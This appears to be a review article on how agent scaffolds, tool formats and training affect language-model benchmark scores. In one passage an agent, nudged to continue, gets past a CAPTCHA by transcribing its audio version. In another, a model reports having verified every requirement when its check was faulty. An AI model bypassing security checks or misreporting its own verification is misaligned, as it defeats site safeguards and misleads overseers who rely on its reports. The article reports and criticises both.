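The evidence that a reviewer helps with tool errors is weak. Starace reports that the planning scaffolds recovered from tool errors more often at Level 2, averaging 57% for the three-role scaffold and 38% for ReAct. But the 57% average gives a single recovered Haiku run the same weight as 53 GPT-5.5 runs. GPT-5.5 recovered in 66% of its affected runs with three roles and 65% with ReAct, and Opus recovered in 29% with both.

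### One step ahead or the whole course

Otani and colleagues kept the tools the same and changed only how far ahead the model planned. Their average result, that planning every call in advance was about as accurate as choosing calls one by one, conceals some large differences between models. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the two methods were less than 4 points apart. The other three differences were between 10 and 17 points, and they did not all favor the same method. This table shows accuracy on two of the five datasets, GrailQA, which asks questions about a database, and a version of HotpotQA that combines up to five questions:

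| Model | GrailQA, whole course | GrailQA, one step | HotpotQA, whole course | HotpotQA, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.4 | 78.2 | 60.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.2 | 74.0 | 51.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 69.1 | 54.5 | 51.9 |

Planning one step at a time dropped Gemini from first to last on GrailQA but raised Qwen from last to first on HotpotQA. Gemini also lost 17.2 points on a third dataset, GraphQ. A regression by Otani and colleagues confirms that Qwen does better on HotpotQA when it plans one step at a time (*p* < 0.01).

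Repeated tool calls may explain Gemini's losses. On GraphQ, it repeated an identical call at least once on 35.8% of the questions when it worked one step at a time, but never when it planned the whole course. Otani and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to change its approach after a failure if it has to rewrite the rest of its plan than if it only has to name the next call. Repetition doesn't always come with a large drop in accuracy, though. GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 39.5% of the HotpotQA questions when working step by step, and its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower.

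Longer chains of dependent calls made the questions harder with both methods and did not generally favor step-by-step work.

### Models often leave their plans

A plan can help only if it affects what the model does next. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested this with three open models under three conditions. In the first, the model worked in a ReAct loop with no plan. In the second, it wrote a plan, which stayed in its context while it worked in the same loop. In the third, the scaffold enforced the plan by controlling the order of the work.

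The enforced plans came in four types: a fixed list, a list that the model revises after each step, a set of subgoals handed to separate workers, and a search that carries out several plans and keeps the best result. The researchers ran everything three times. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on SWE-bench Verified:

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan in context | Best enforced type |
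|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.0 | 48.0 | 91.8 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 79.6 (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 60.0 (subgoals) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 (subgoals) |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 (subgoals) |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 (subgoals) |

Merely having a plan in context changed these scores by less than 5 points. On SWE-bench, the plan helped Qwen and slightly hurt DeepSeek, but Qwen's score without a plan varied enough between runs that this difference could be due to chance.

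One reason is that the models often did not follow their plans. On ALFWorld, SWE-bench and the web benchmark Mind2Web, they completed every planned step in order in only 12% to 45% of runs. On ALFWorld, the share was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven. These figures are rough, because the program that matched steps to actions agreed only modestly with human judges (a kappa of 0.31 to 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the judges agreed with each other no better. Skipping a step can also be sensible if it proves unnecessary.

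Enforcement helped much more. Part of the gain from search comes from extra attempts, so the researchers gave ReAct three attempts and had the same judge pick the best one. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, but it was not the best type for every model. Compared with subgoals, search raised DeepSeek's ALFWorld score from 84.0% to 91.8% but lowered Gemma's from 60.0% to 49.5%.

The models were also poor at choosing a type of plan for each task, doing no better than if the same mix of plan types had been assigned at random. Ratings of the plans didn't predict success either. Another model rated DeepSeek's step-by-step plans higher than its search plans (2.84 versus 2.53 out of 3), but the step-by-step plans had a lower success rate (64% versus 91%).

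### The format of the plan

The format of a plan may suit one model better than another. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) compared four formats on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. A planner saw the task and the first screen, then wrote a plan as a numbered list of subgoals, a narrative, pseudocode or a checklist of requirements. An executor then had up to 30 actions to finish the task. They used 158 tasks that an agent without a separate planner had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models.

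They ran every format five times and split the success rate into two parts. One is the share of tasks solved at least once, and the other is how often the agent repeated its success on those tasks. The success rate is their product. When GPT-4.1-mini carried out its own narrative plans, for example, it solved 5.1% of the tasks at least once and succeeded in 75% of its runs on them, which gives 0.051 × 0.75 = 3.8%. These are the success rates when each model wrote and carried out its own plans:

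| Model | Numbered list | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 5.5% |

Switching from narratives to checklists lowered GPT's score and raised Qwen's, but the differences depend on very few tasks. GPT solved eight tasks at least once with narratives and seven with checklists, while Qwen solved six with narratives and eight with checklists. Zambrano and colleagues suggest that GPT did better with narratives because it was trained on ordinary prose, but they did not test this.

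They also attribute every success on the hard tasks to planning, because the agent had failed all of them without it. Some of these successes could be luck. An agent with a 1% chance of success on a task would fail 25 times in a row with probability 0.99<sup>25</sup> ≈ 78%. The planning experiments then ran each task about 195 more times. At the same 1% rate, the chance of at least one success in those runs is 1 − 0.99<sup>195</sup> ≈ 86%. Luck does not explain why GPT repeated its successes with narrative plans in three runs out of four, but rerunning the agent without plans would have been a better control.

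### Two planning abilities

A planning stage may also fail because it requires an ability the model lacks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models 1,040 planning questions of eight types. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or inside OpenCode with files for tracking which states they had explored. Not every model completed the OpenCode condition.

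The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted two abilities better than one. The researchers call the first operational reasoning, which means judging what actions are possible now and what they would change. The second, structural enumeration, means working out which facts or actions can ever be reached and which facts every successful plan must pass through. In the best-fitting model, the probability of a correct answer is

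*P* = σ(θ<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>) × σ(θ<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the model's two abilities, and *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> are the question's difficulty on each. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the model succeeds 12% of the time. Raising the first to 0.95 increases that to only 19%.

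With written reasoning, estimated operational ability rose by 1.81 on this scale and structural ability fell by 0.39. With the file-based scaffold, operational ability rose by 1.97 and structural ability fell by 1.19. Qwen3.5-27B also did worse with the scaffold than with written reasoning alone, scoring 53.6% in OpenCode, 62.0% with reasoning and 47.8% when answering directly. A prompt that asked specifically for structural reasoning improved most Qwen models on the structural questions but lowered the scores of all three Gemma 4 models.

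Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B the missing information. On questions about which facts are reachable, a complete list of reachable facts raised accuracy from 55.4% to 70.0%, while a partial list lowered it to 36.9%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly. The complete list hardly helped on the other two kinds of structural question. A scaffold that had the model analyze its failures and try again raised both abilities, so structural ability was not entirely fixed. All of these models have 27 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

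### What a planning stage supplies

Together, these experiments suggest that a planning stage mainly helps a model organize its work. It can keep the model from repeating failed calls and, if the scaffold enforces the plan, from departing from that plan. It doesn't reliably provide the knowledge the model needs to write a correct plan, and the results with partial lists suggest that incomplete guidance can be worse than none.

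Planning the whole course helped Gemini models most clearly, with two of them each gaining 15 points or more in separate studies. The choice of scaffold made little difference for GPT-5.5. Haiku did much better when a reviewer could reject its answer than when it had to work from a single plan. Planning habits learned in training may contribute to these differences, but none of the studies tested that.

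Swapping plans between models can help to separate poor planning from poor execution. When Zambrano and colleagues did this with plans written as numbered lists, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 9 of the 158 hard tasks at least once with its own plans and 17 with plans from GPT-4.1-mini. This suggests that Gemini's own plans limited its performance, though with pseudocode plans it did slightly better using its own than using GPT's. Starace used the same model in every role, so the GAIA results can't show whether Haiku would have done better with a plan from Opus.

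## Why does a scaffold suit one model and not another?

A scaffold suits a model when it accepts tool calls in the form the model tends to write and compensates for the model's recurring mistakes. Many of those mistakes come from training, so a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. Researchers have tested the effects of tool formats and training directly by changing one and measuring the result. The evidence on error feedback, stopping rules and self-checks comes mostly from reading trajectories, which can show how a run failed but not how much of a score difference that kind of failure explains.

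### Whether failures come back as usable feedback

Models usually repair an error once they know about it. Li and colleagues examined ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task, once in OpenHands and once in PI. They found 192 points where the model could respond to a failure, and in 180 of them it acted without any prompt from the scaffold. Most often it diagnosed or patched the problem, which worked in 116 of 133 cases. Runs that passed used this response more often than runs that failed (81% versus 56%) and almost never repeated a failed action.

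The scaffold helps mainly by making sure the model learns when a command has failed, as in the two Kimi K3 runs that hung in the image editor GIMP. In PI, the first GIMP command never returned, so Kimi had no feedback to work with. In openJiuwen, the first two GIMP commands crashed, and Kimi used the error messages to simplify its script. The third command hung, but it timed out, which let Kimi recover.

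Commands that never returned blocked 34 of the five models' 915 PI runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench, or about 4%, so hangs can't explain large differences for all five. They matter most for a model that doesn't set time limits. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in PI, and it had its best scores there on two of the three benchmarks. This fits the idea that a minimal scaffold suits a model that manages its own commands. Adding a default time limit to PI and rerunning the same tasks would test this, but Li and colleagues did not do so.

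Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failure. This rule ended 55 of Kimi's runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of them, Kimi was resending an edit call that lacked its required content. Kimi had finished its design for a task called payments-pipeline-fix, but it sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

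A rough calculation suggests that this habit could account for much of the difference between Kimi's scores in the two scaffolds. Over all 282 tasks, Kimi averaged about 53% in openJiuwen and 38% in OpenHands, a gap of 15 points. If the 48 stopped runs had averaged 53%, Kimi's OpenHands average would have risen by 48 × 0.53 / 282 ≈ 9 points. The true figure could be lower, because a model may be more likely to get stuck on hard tasks that it would have failed anyway.

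### Edit formats

Coding agents change files with an edit tool, and two formats are common. One is Claude Code's search-and-replace, which needs an exact copy of the old text and also fails if that text appears in several places. The other is a patch, in which the model marks the lines to remove and add, usually with some unchanged lines to show where they belong:

```
 def price(total, tax):
-    return total
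+    return total + tax
```

Codex's patch tool, apply_patch, expects OpenAI's own version of the patch format. Willison (2026) notes in *Better Models* that OpenAI has described training its models to use this tool well.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, Bölük (2026) changed only the scaffold's edit tool. Each task was to fix a small artificial bug, such as a swapped operator, in a file from React, a library for building web pages. Sixteen models attempted 180 tasks three times with each of three edit tools: patches, search-and-replace, and a new format called hashline. Hashline shows every line with a number and a short code computed from the line's content. The model uses these tags to identify the lines to change, so it doesn't have to reproduce the old text.

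Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. They failed 50.7% of the time with Grok 4 and 46.2% with GLM-4.7. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline, so the patch format accounted for most of its failures. Bölük also cites results from Aider, another coding tool, where changing the format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the better format because it couldn't reliably write valid edits.

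This is good evidence that the format itself causes large differences. But the effect may not be as large on harder tasks, because these bugs were so simple that writing the edit was a large part of the work. Bölük also invented the winning format, so an independent test would be useful.

Newer models can be worse than older ones at using an unfamiliar tool. PI's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. In *Better Models*, the post Willison was commenting on, Ronacher (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to these replacements, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". PI rejected these calls, although the old and new texts were correct in every one that Ronacher inspected. Older Claude models did not make this mistake.

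A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the failure, but when Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate. Turning on strict mode, which appears to prevent the model from writing fields the tool doesn't allow, eliminated the failures.

These changes can stop the errors, but they don't explain why newer models make them. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code's edit tool takes a single replacement with one optional setting, and the program silently discards unknown fields. A model trained there could add a stray field, complete the task and still receive its reward. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic hasn't published its training setup. An unfamiliar format probably doesn't cause the errors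 on its own. PI's tool also differs from the patch format of OpenAI's coding models, yet the ones Ronacher tested didn't have the problem.

These errors may not explain Claude Opus 5's low Terminal-Bench score in PI, because Ronacher tested earlier models and a rejected edit usually adds one step rather than causing the whole task to fail. Rerunning Opus 5 in PI with strict mode would show whether the errors affect its score.

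### Training in the scaffold that the test uses

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately in four scaffolds. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task many times and the training favors whatever it did in successful attempts. They then tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the scaffold that it had trained in:

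| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| PI | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Before training, the model scored 30.8 points lower in Codex than in Qwen Code, its native scaffold. Training on only 293 tasks reduced the gap to 8.8 points, so most of the original gap probably came from unfamiliarity with Codex rather than weak coding. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Codex's tool definitions and its ways of managing context and submitting patches, but they did not test these separately. The model also gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, but this is a difference of three tasks and could be chance.

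### Moving a trained model to another scaffold

Most public training data for coding agents comes from OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, examined how models trained for agent work perform elsewhere. They took four such models and the two base models from which other teams had trained them, and compared their scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
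|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B (base)* | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| *Qwen3-30B-A3B (base)* | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego and Nebius trained on OpenHands data, and Nex-N1 trained on a mixture of formats. The trained models' scores varied by 28 to 44 points across scaffolds, compared with 14 and 21 points for the base models. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training causes the divergence.

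The table also supports a milder reading, that training usually helped in every scaffold but helped more in some than in others, because the trained models beat their base models in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The base models also look less stable in relative terms. Qwen3-32B's best score is 3.6 times its worst, compared with 2.1 times for SERA. The trained models' OpenHands scores are published results rather than new runs, so some of the drop from OpenHands could reflect differences in testing.

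Training lowered a score in only one case, when SWE-Lego ran in OpenCode. SWE-Lego wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not parse, and most of its runs contained no usable action.

### Do planning habits explain the gap?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that the main problem is a mismatch in planning habits, such as how finely a model divides its work, when it stops exploring and starts editing, and what it does after a failure. They first tested how much planning matters by running Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code with plans from different sources. It solved 42.8% of the tasks with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan, 49.2% with a plan from a much larger Qwen model, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With plans from Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than Sonnet, it solved 54.2% to 56.0%.

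This shows that a good plan helps this model a lot, but not that planning explains the differences between scaffolds, because the scaffold stayed the same throughout. The planner also had up to 500 turns to explore the code before writing the plan, so Sonnet's plan could include the bug's location and much of the solution.

They then tried to teach the model to plan. GLM-4.7 worked on coding tasks in Claude Code, first writing a plan and then carrying it out. The researchers kept 576 successful runs and trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to imitate them. The table shows its scores before and after training, both without a plan and with a plan that it wrote itself:

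| Scaffold | No plan, before | No plan, after | Own plan, before | Own plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 42.4 |

The trained model also did well in a newer version of Claude Code, scoring 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general planning skill that carries over to other scaffolds. But the gains were much larger in Claude Code, and those in OpenCode are small enough to be due to chance. Training also reversed which scaffold suited the model better. Without a plan, the model scored 3.2 points higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training, and 5.2 points higher in Claude Code afterward.

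It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from planning. Training on only the planning part of each run raised the no-plan score in Claude Code to 53.8%, slightly more than training on whole runs did. This seems to favor the planning explanation, but the planning part averaged about 25 turns per task, and much of it could have taught the model how to search and read files with Claude Code's tools. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the controls that would settle this, such as training only on the part that carries out the plan.

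### Changing only the tool format after training

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, ran a cleaner test of tool formats with small Qwen models. They trained each model with 13 simple tools in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, then merged the tools into five that did the same things. For example, the call that moves the agent to a countertop changed from `Go(receptacle="countertop 1")` to `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="countertop 1")`.

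The comparison covered three scaffolds. The most basic gave a one-line description of each tool and returned only the plain result of each action. The second also listed the tools usable at each step. The most informative added detailed tool descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying.

In the basic scaffold, one trained version of Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on only 2.7% of the tasks after the format changed, while the same model without that training succeeded on 13.5%. A milder change, which only renamed the tools and their parameters, lowered the success rate much less.

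The researchers traced the failures in versions trained with a second method. With the basic scaffold, 81.2% of calls were invalid after the change. The model wrote calls such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which didn't exist in either format. With the most informative scaffold, 95.7% of calls were valid, and the success rate fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. With the middle scaffold, 75.1% of calls were still invalid, so a list of usable tools was not enough to prevent most of these errors.

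Part of the informative scaffold's advantage may come from the extra help it gives during the test, rather than from better habits learned in training. But this help was less useful to a model that had first trained without it. With the first training method, a 7B model that trained with the basic scaffold and then moved to the most informative one scored 22.5 points lower than a model that had trained with the most informative one from the start.

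Coding agents can have a similar problem. *CoTrace* (2026) compared three versions of a model in mini-SWE-agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The version trained by imitating recorded runs solved 24.7%, while the other two solved 34.7% and 36.7%. In a scaffold developed alongside it, the imitation-trained version solved 35.0%. The number of runs that ended without a patch fell by 91, from 155 to 64, but only about 31 more tasks were solved, so failing to submit a patch was only part of the problem.

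### Training across several scaffolds

Training a model in one scaffold often helps it in others. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in ZeroClaw gained 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three produced larger gains of 9.5 and 20.3 points, but in that case the model had trained in the scaffolds it was tested in.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, provide a stricter test. They wrote three versions of each of five scaffold parts: the instructions, the tools, the form of the results, the context management and the workflow. These combine into 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 scaffolds. They trained on 18, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared exactly twice. They then tested on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on ClawGym-Bench,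 a set of general computer tasks:

| Training | Original scaffold | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| Original scaffold only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training in 18 scaffolds made the model much less dependent on the original scaffold, and its performance in that scaffold barely fell. The model improved less in Claude Code than in the new combinations, which reused parts it had already seen. More variety did not always help. With a smaller model and the same training budget, training in all 243 scaffolds worked less well than training in the 18.

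Some developers already train their models not to rely on one scaffold. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the KwaiKAT team randomly rewrites tool names, argument formats, outputs and prompts when training its coding model.

Even so, training a model across scaffolds does not make it act the same way in each one. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) measured what share of a model's actions were of each kind, then compared these shares on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The same model's shares differed by 0.17 to 0.35 between any two of the four scaffolds. Within a single scaffold, they differed by at most 0.003 before and after additional training across scaffolds. Some of the difference between scaffolds is unavoidable because they offer different tools.

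### Output limits and stopping rules

A scaffold can also end a run that was going well. OpenCode and PI both end a run when a response reaches the output limit. OpenCode's limit probably lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score, although the test with a higher limit was inconclusive. OpenHands continues the run, and openJiuwen asks the model to continue from where it stopped, with its partial reasoning intact. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, 48 of which scored above zero. Li and colleagues compared six pairs of Kimi runs between openJiuwen and PI, and this feature decided the outcome in two. A model that writes long responses will benefit from it more than one that works in short steps.

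A scaffold's limits can also conflict with a model's training. Thangarajah and colleagues found that SERA and Nex-N1, which were trained with a 32,768-token context, failed in Claude Code because of its fixed 32,000-token output limit. Extending the models' context fixed the failures, which confirmed the cause in this case.

Some scaffolds keep a run going after the model has tried to stop. On one TUA-Bench task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. Under the PI, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. PI and DeepSeek Harness then ended the run, which scored zero. openJiuwen twice sent a standard message telling the model to continue with the original task. The model then installed a speech recognizer, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and earned full marks.

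openJiuwen sent that message in 9 of GPT's 120 TUA-Bench tasks, and this was the only one in which GPT's result was different from its results in both PI and DeepSeek Harness. The rule therefore explains very little of GPT's average score. The higher score here also rewarded GPT for getting around a security check after it had correctly asked for help.

### Self-checks that confirm a wrong answer

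Li and colleagues also read all 45 Terminal-Bench runs that Kimi failed in openJiuwen. openJiuwen had condensed the history in only one of the 63 tasks, so lost context was not the main problem. Thirty-five of the failed runs ended with a final report, and every report stated that Kimi had verified all the requirements. In three of those 35 runs, Kimi had detected a discrepancy but attributed it to something other than its own work.

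One task was to design a chip for a simple game console. The chip's video output had to match a reference image exactly, but the agent didn't have the image and had to devise its own check. In openJiuwen, Kimi built a software model of the console and made repairs that removed most of the mismatch. It then compared frame 60 from its software model with frame 40 from the chip, found no difference and reported a perfect match. When openJiuwen prompted it to check the requirements again, Kimi used seven more turns on the same faulty comparison. The benchmark found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440 and gave the run zero. In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed.

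Kimi ran only once in each scaffold, so this pair doesn't show that DeepSeek Harness makes Kimi check its work better. On another task, Kimi failed the same two tests in PI and in openJiuwen, which suggests that poor checking comes mostly from the model. openJiuwen's request for a final check appeared in 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it didn't decide the result in any pair that Li and colleagues examined. A better test would give Kimi a reliable way to check its output and see whether the differences between scaffolds shrink.

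## Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Newer models often lose less performance than their predecessors when moved to a simpler scaffold, which fits the common belief that scaffolds matter less as models improve. But some aids help a weaker model and hurt a stronger one, so a stronger model can still be sensitive to its scaffold while benefiting from different features. Broad comparisons also disagree. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds, but only when tasks gave partial credit. Starace predicted the same pattern on GAIA but did not find it.

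### The first results, from 2022, pointed the other way

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few solved problems before each test question. Some prompts included only the answers to these problems, while others also included the reasoning. The reasoning helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. It more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Smaller models produced "fluent but illogical" reasoning and scored lower than they did with answer-only examples.

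The gains also depended on how hard the problems were. On the easiest set, where each problem took a single step, the reasoning examples had a tiny or negative effect. The examples therefore helped sufficiently capable models on harder problems.

The ReAct loop had a similar history. With prompting alone, it did worst of four methods on the two smaller PaLM models. Yao and colleagues then trained those models on 3,000 successful runs of each method, and ReAct became the best of the four on HotpotQA. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 62-billion-parameter model, whichever method the larger model used. The smaller models were evidently large enough to use the loop but couldn't learn it from a few examples in a prompt. Developers now train models to reason and use tools, so the size threshold from 2022 is a poor guide to current models.

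### Tool interfaces that matter less to newer models

*MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale Labs, supports the common belief. It offered models the same operations in two forms. One was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which describes each tool to the model by name, purpose and parameters. The other was a command-line interface (CLI), where the model types commands and looks up how they work. The researchers generated the commands from the MCP descriptions, so neither form could do more than the other.

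The comparison covered 50 long tasks in two simulated businesses, one with about 2,000 records and one with more than 30,000, and each task was run at least four times per interface. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the data-heavy tasks about 17.7% of the time with commands and 8.5% with MCP, but on the lighter tasks it did better with MCP (11.8%) than with commands (7.3%). The newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same with both interfaces.

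The comparison between the two Opus models is weaker than it looks, because Opus 4.8's similar scores are for the full task set, where Opus 4.6's opposite results would also largely cancel out. If each business had 25 tasks, Opus 4.6 would score 12.5% overall with commands and about 10.2% with MCP, a gap of only 2.4 points.

GPT-5.4 provides firmer evidence, since Hou and colleagues ran the same model in the same scaffold with its reasoning turned off and on. With reasoning off, it completed almost no tasks, but it met about 9 points more of the grading criteria with commands than with MCP. With reasoning on, it completed many more tasks and the two interfaces were almost level. The types of error suggest why:

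| Type of error | Reasoning off, MCP | Reasoning off, CLI | Reasoning on, MCP | Reasoning on, CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong tool | 20% | 11% | 7% | 9% |
| Writing a bad query | 36% | 23% | 16% | 10% |

Commands reduced both types of error when the model wasn't reasoning. Reasoning removed most of the same errors, which left less for the interface to fix.

The interface still affected cost. GPT-5.5 cost $25.20 per solved task with MCP and $12.80 with commands, while Opus 4.8 cost $18.90 with MCP and $25.10 with commands. Hou and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolds. Claude Code, which ran Opus, saves large tool results to files, whereas the OpenAI software that ran GPT-5.5 resends them with later calls.

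### Losses in a plain scaffold

Native scaffolds have also lost some of their advantage. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared GPT models in Codex and in Terminus-2, which offers only a shell. Codex was ahead by 25% with GPT-5 but by only 4% with the newer GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 in Terminus-2, higher than the 53.4 Anthropic had reported.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent on repairing reported bugs and found a less regular pattern. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the early R1, larger for V3 and V3.1, and almost gone for V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 in OpenCode and 33.7 in mini-SWE-agent. On open-ended work in code repositories, however, stronger models gained more from OpenCode, according to the summary in *Harness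 Leverage Across Model Size* (2026).

The most recent evidence comes from Ramp, a business software company, which tested models in their native scaffolds and in a generic one with only a shell. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the change in score for 13 models with their ratings on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. These are the three smallest and three largest losses:

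| Model | Index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Across the 13 models, the index accounted for 30% of the variation in the losses (*p* = 0.051). This is suggestive, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. Terra also led Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points in the native scaffolds but trailed it by 10.6 in the generic one.

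The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. The two highest-rated models in the table are Anthropic's, and OpenAI's models have two of the three largest losses. The native scaffolds also differ, so a small loss could mean the model adapts well or its native scaffold isn't very good. Outsiders can't easily check which, because Ramp built its private benchmark from its own code, according to the AI company InstaLILY.

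### Aids that hurt the stronger model

Adding help to a scaffold gives different results from taking it away with a plain one, most clearly in *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), a test of scientific discovery. The test altered known laws of physics, for instance by changing an exponent in the law of gravity, so that a model couldn't rely on memory. The model chose the inputs for simulated experiments, received the results and had to find the altered formula. An answer counted as correct if it had the right mathematical form, even with the wrong constants.

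Each of 11 models attempted 324 tasks four times with a tool for running Python code and four times without it:

| Model | Without code | With code | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1% | 14.7% | +9.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 18.9% | +13.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.9% | 13.3% | +4.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.5% | 31.4% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9% | 33.7% | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 37.4% | −6.0 |
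| o4-mini | 47.8% | 45.1% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 40.9% | −9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.7% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 73.3% | −2.6 |

All five models that scored below 40% without code improved with it, and all six that scored above 40% got worse. The largest loss was in the middle of the range, so the harm did not keep growing with ability. The two best models each lost about 1.9 standard errors, which is small enough to be chance.

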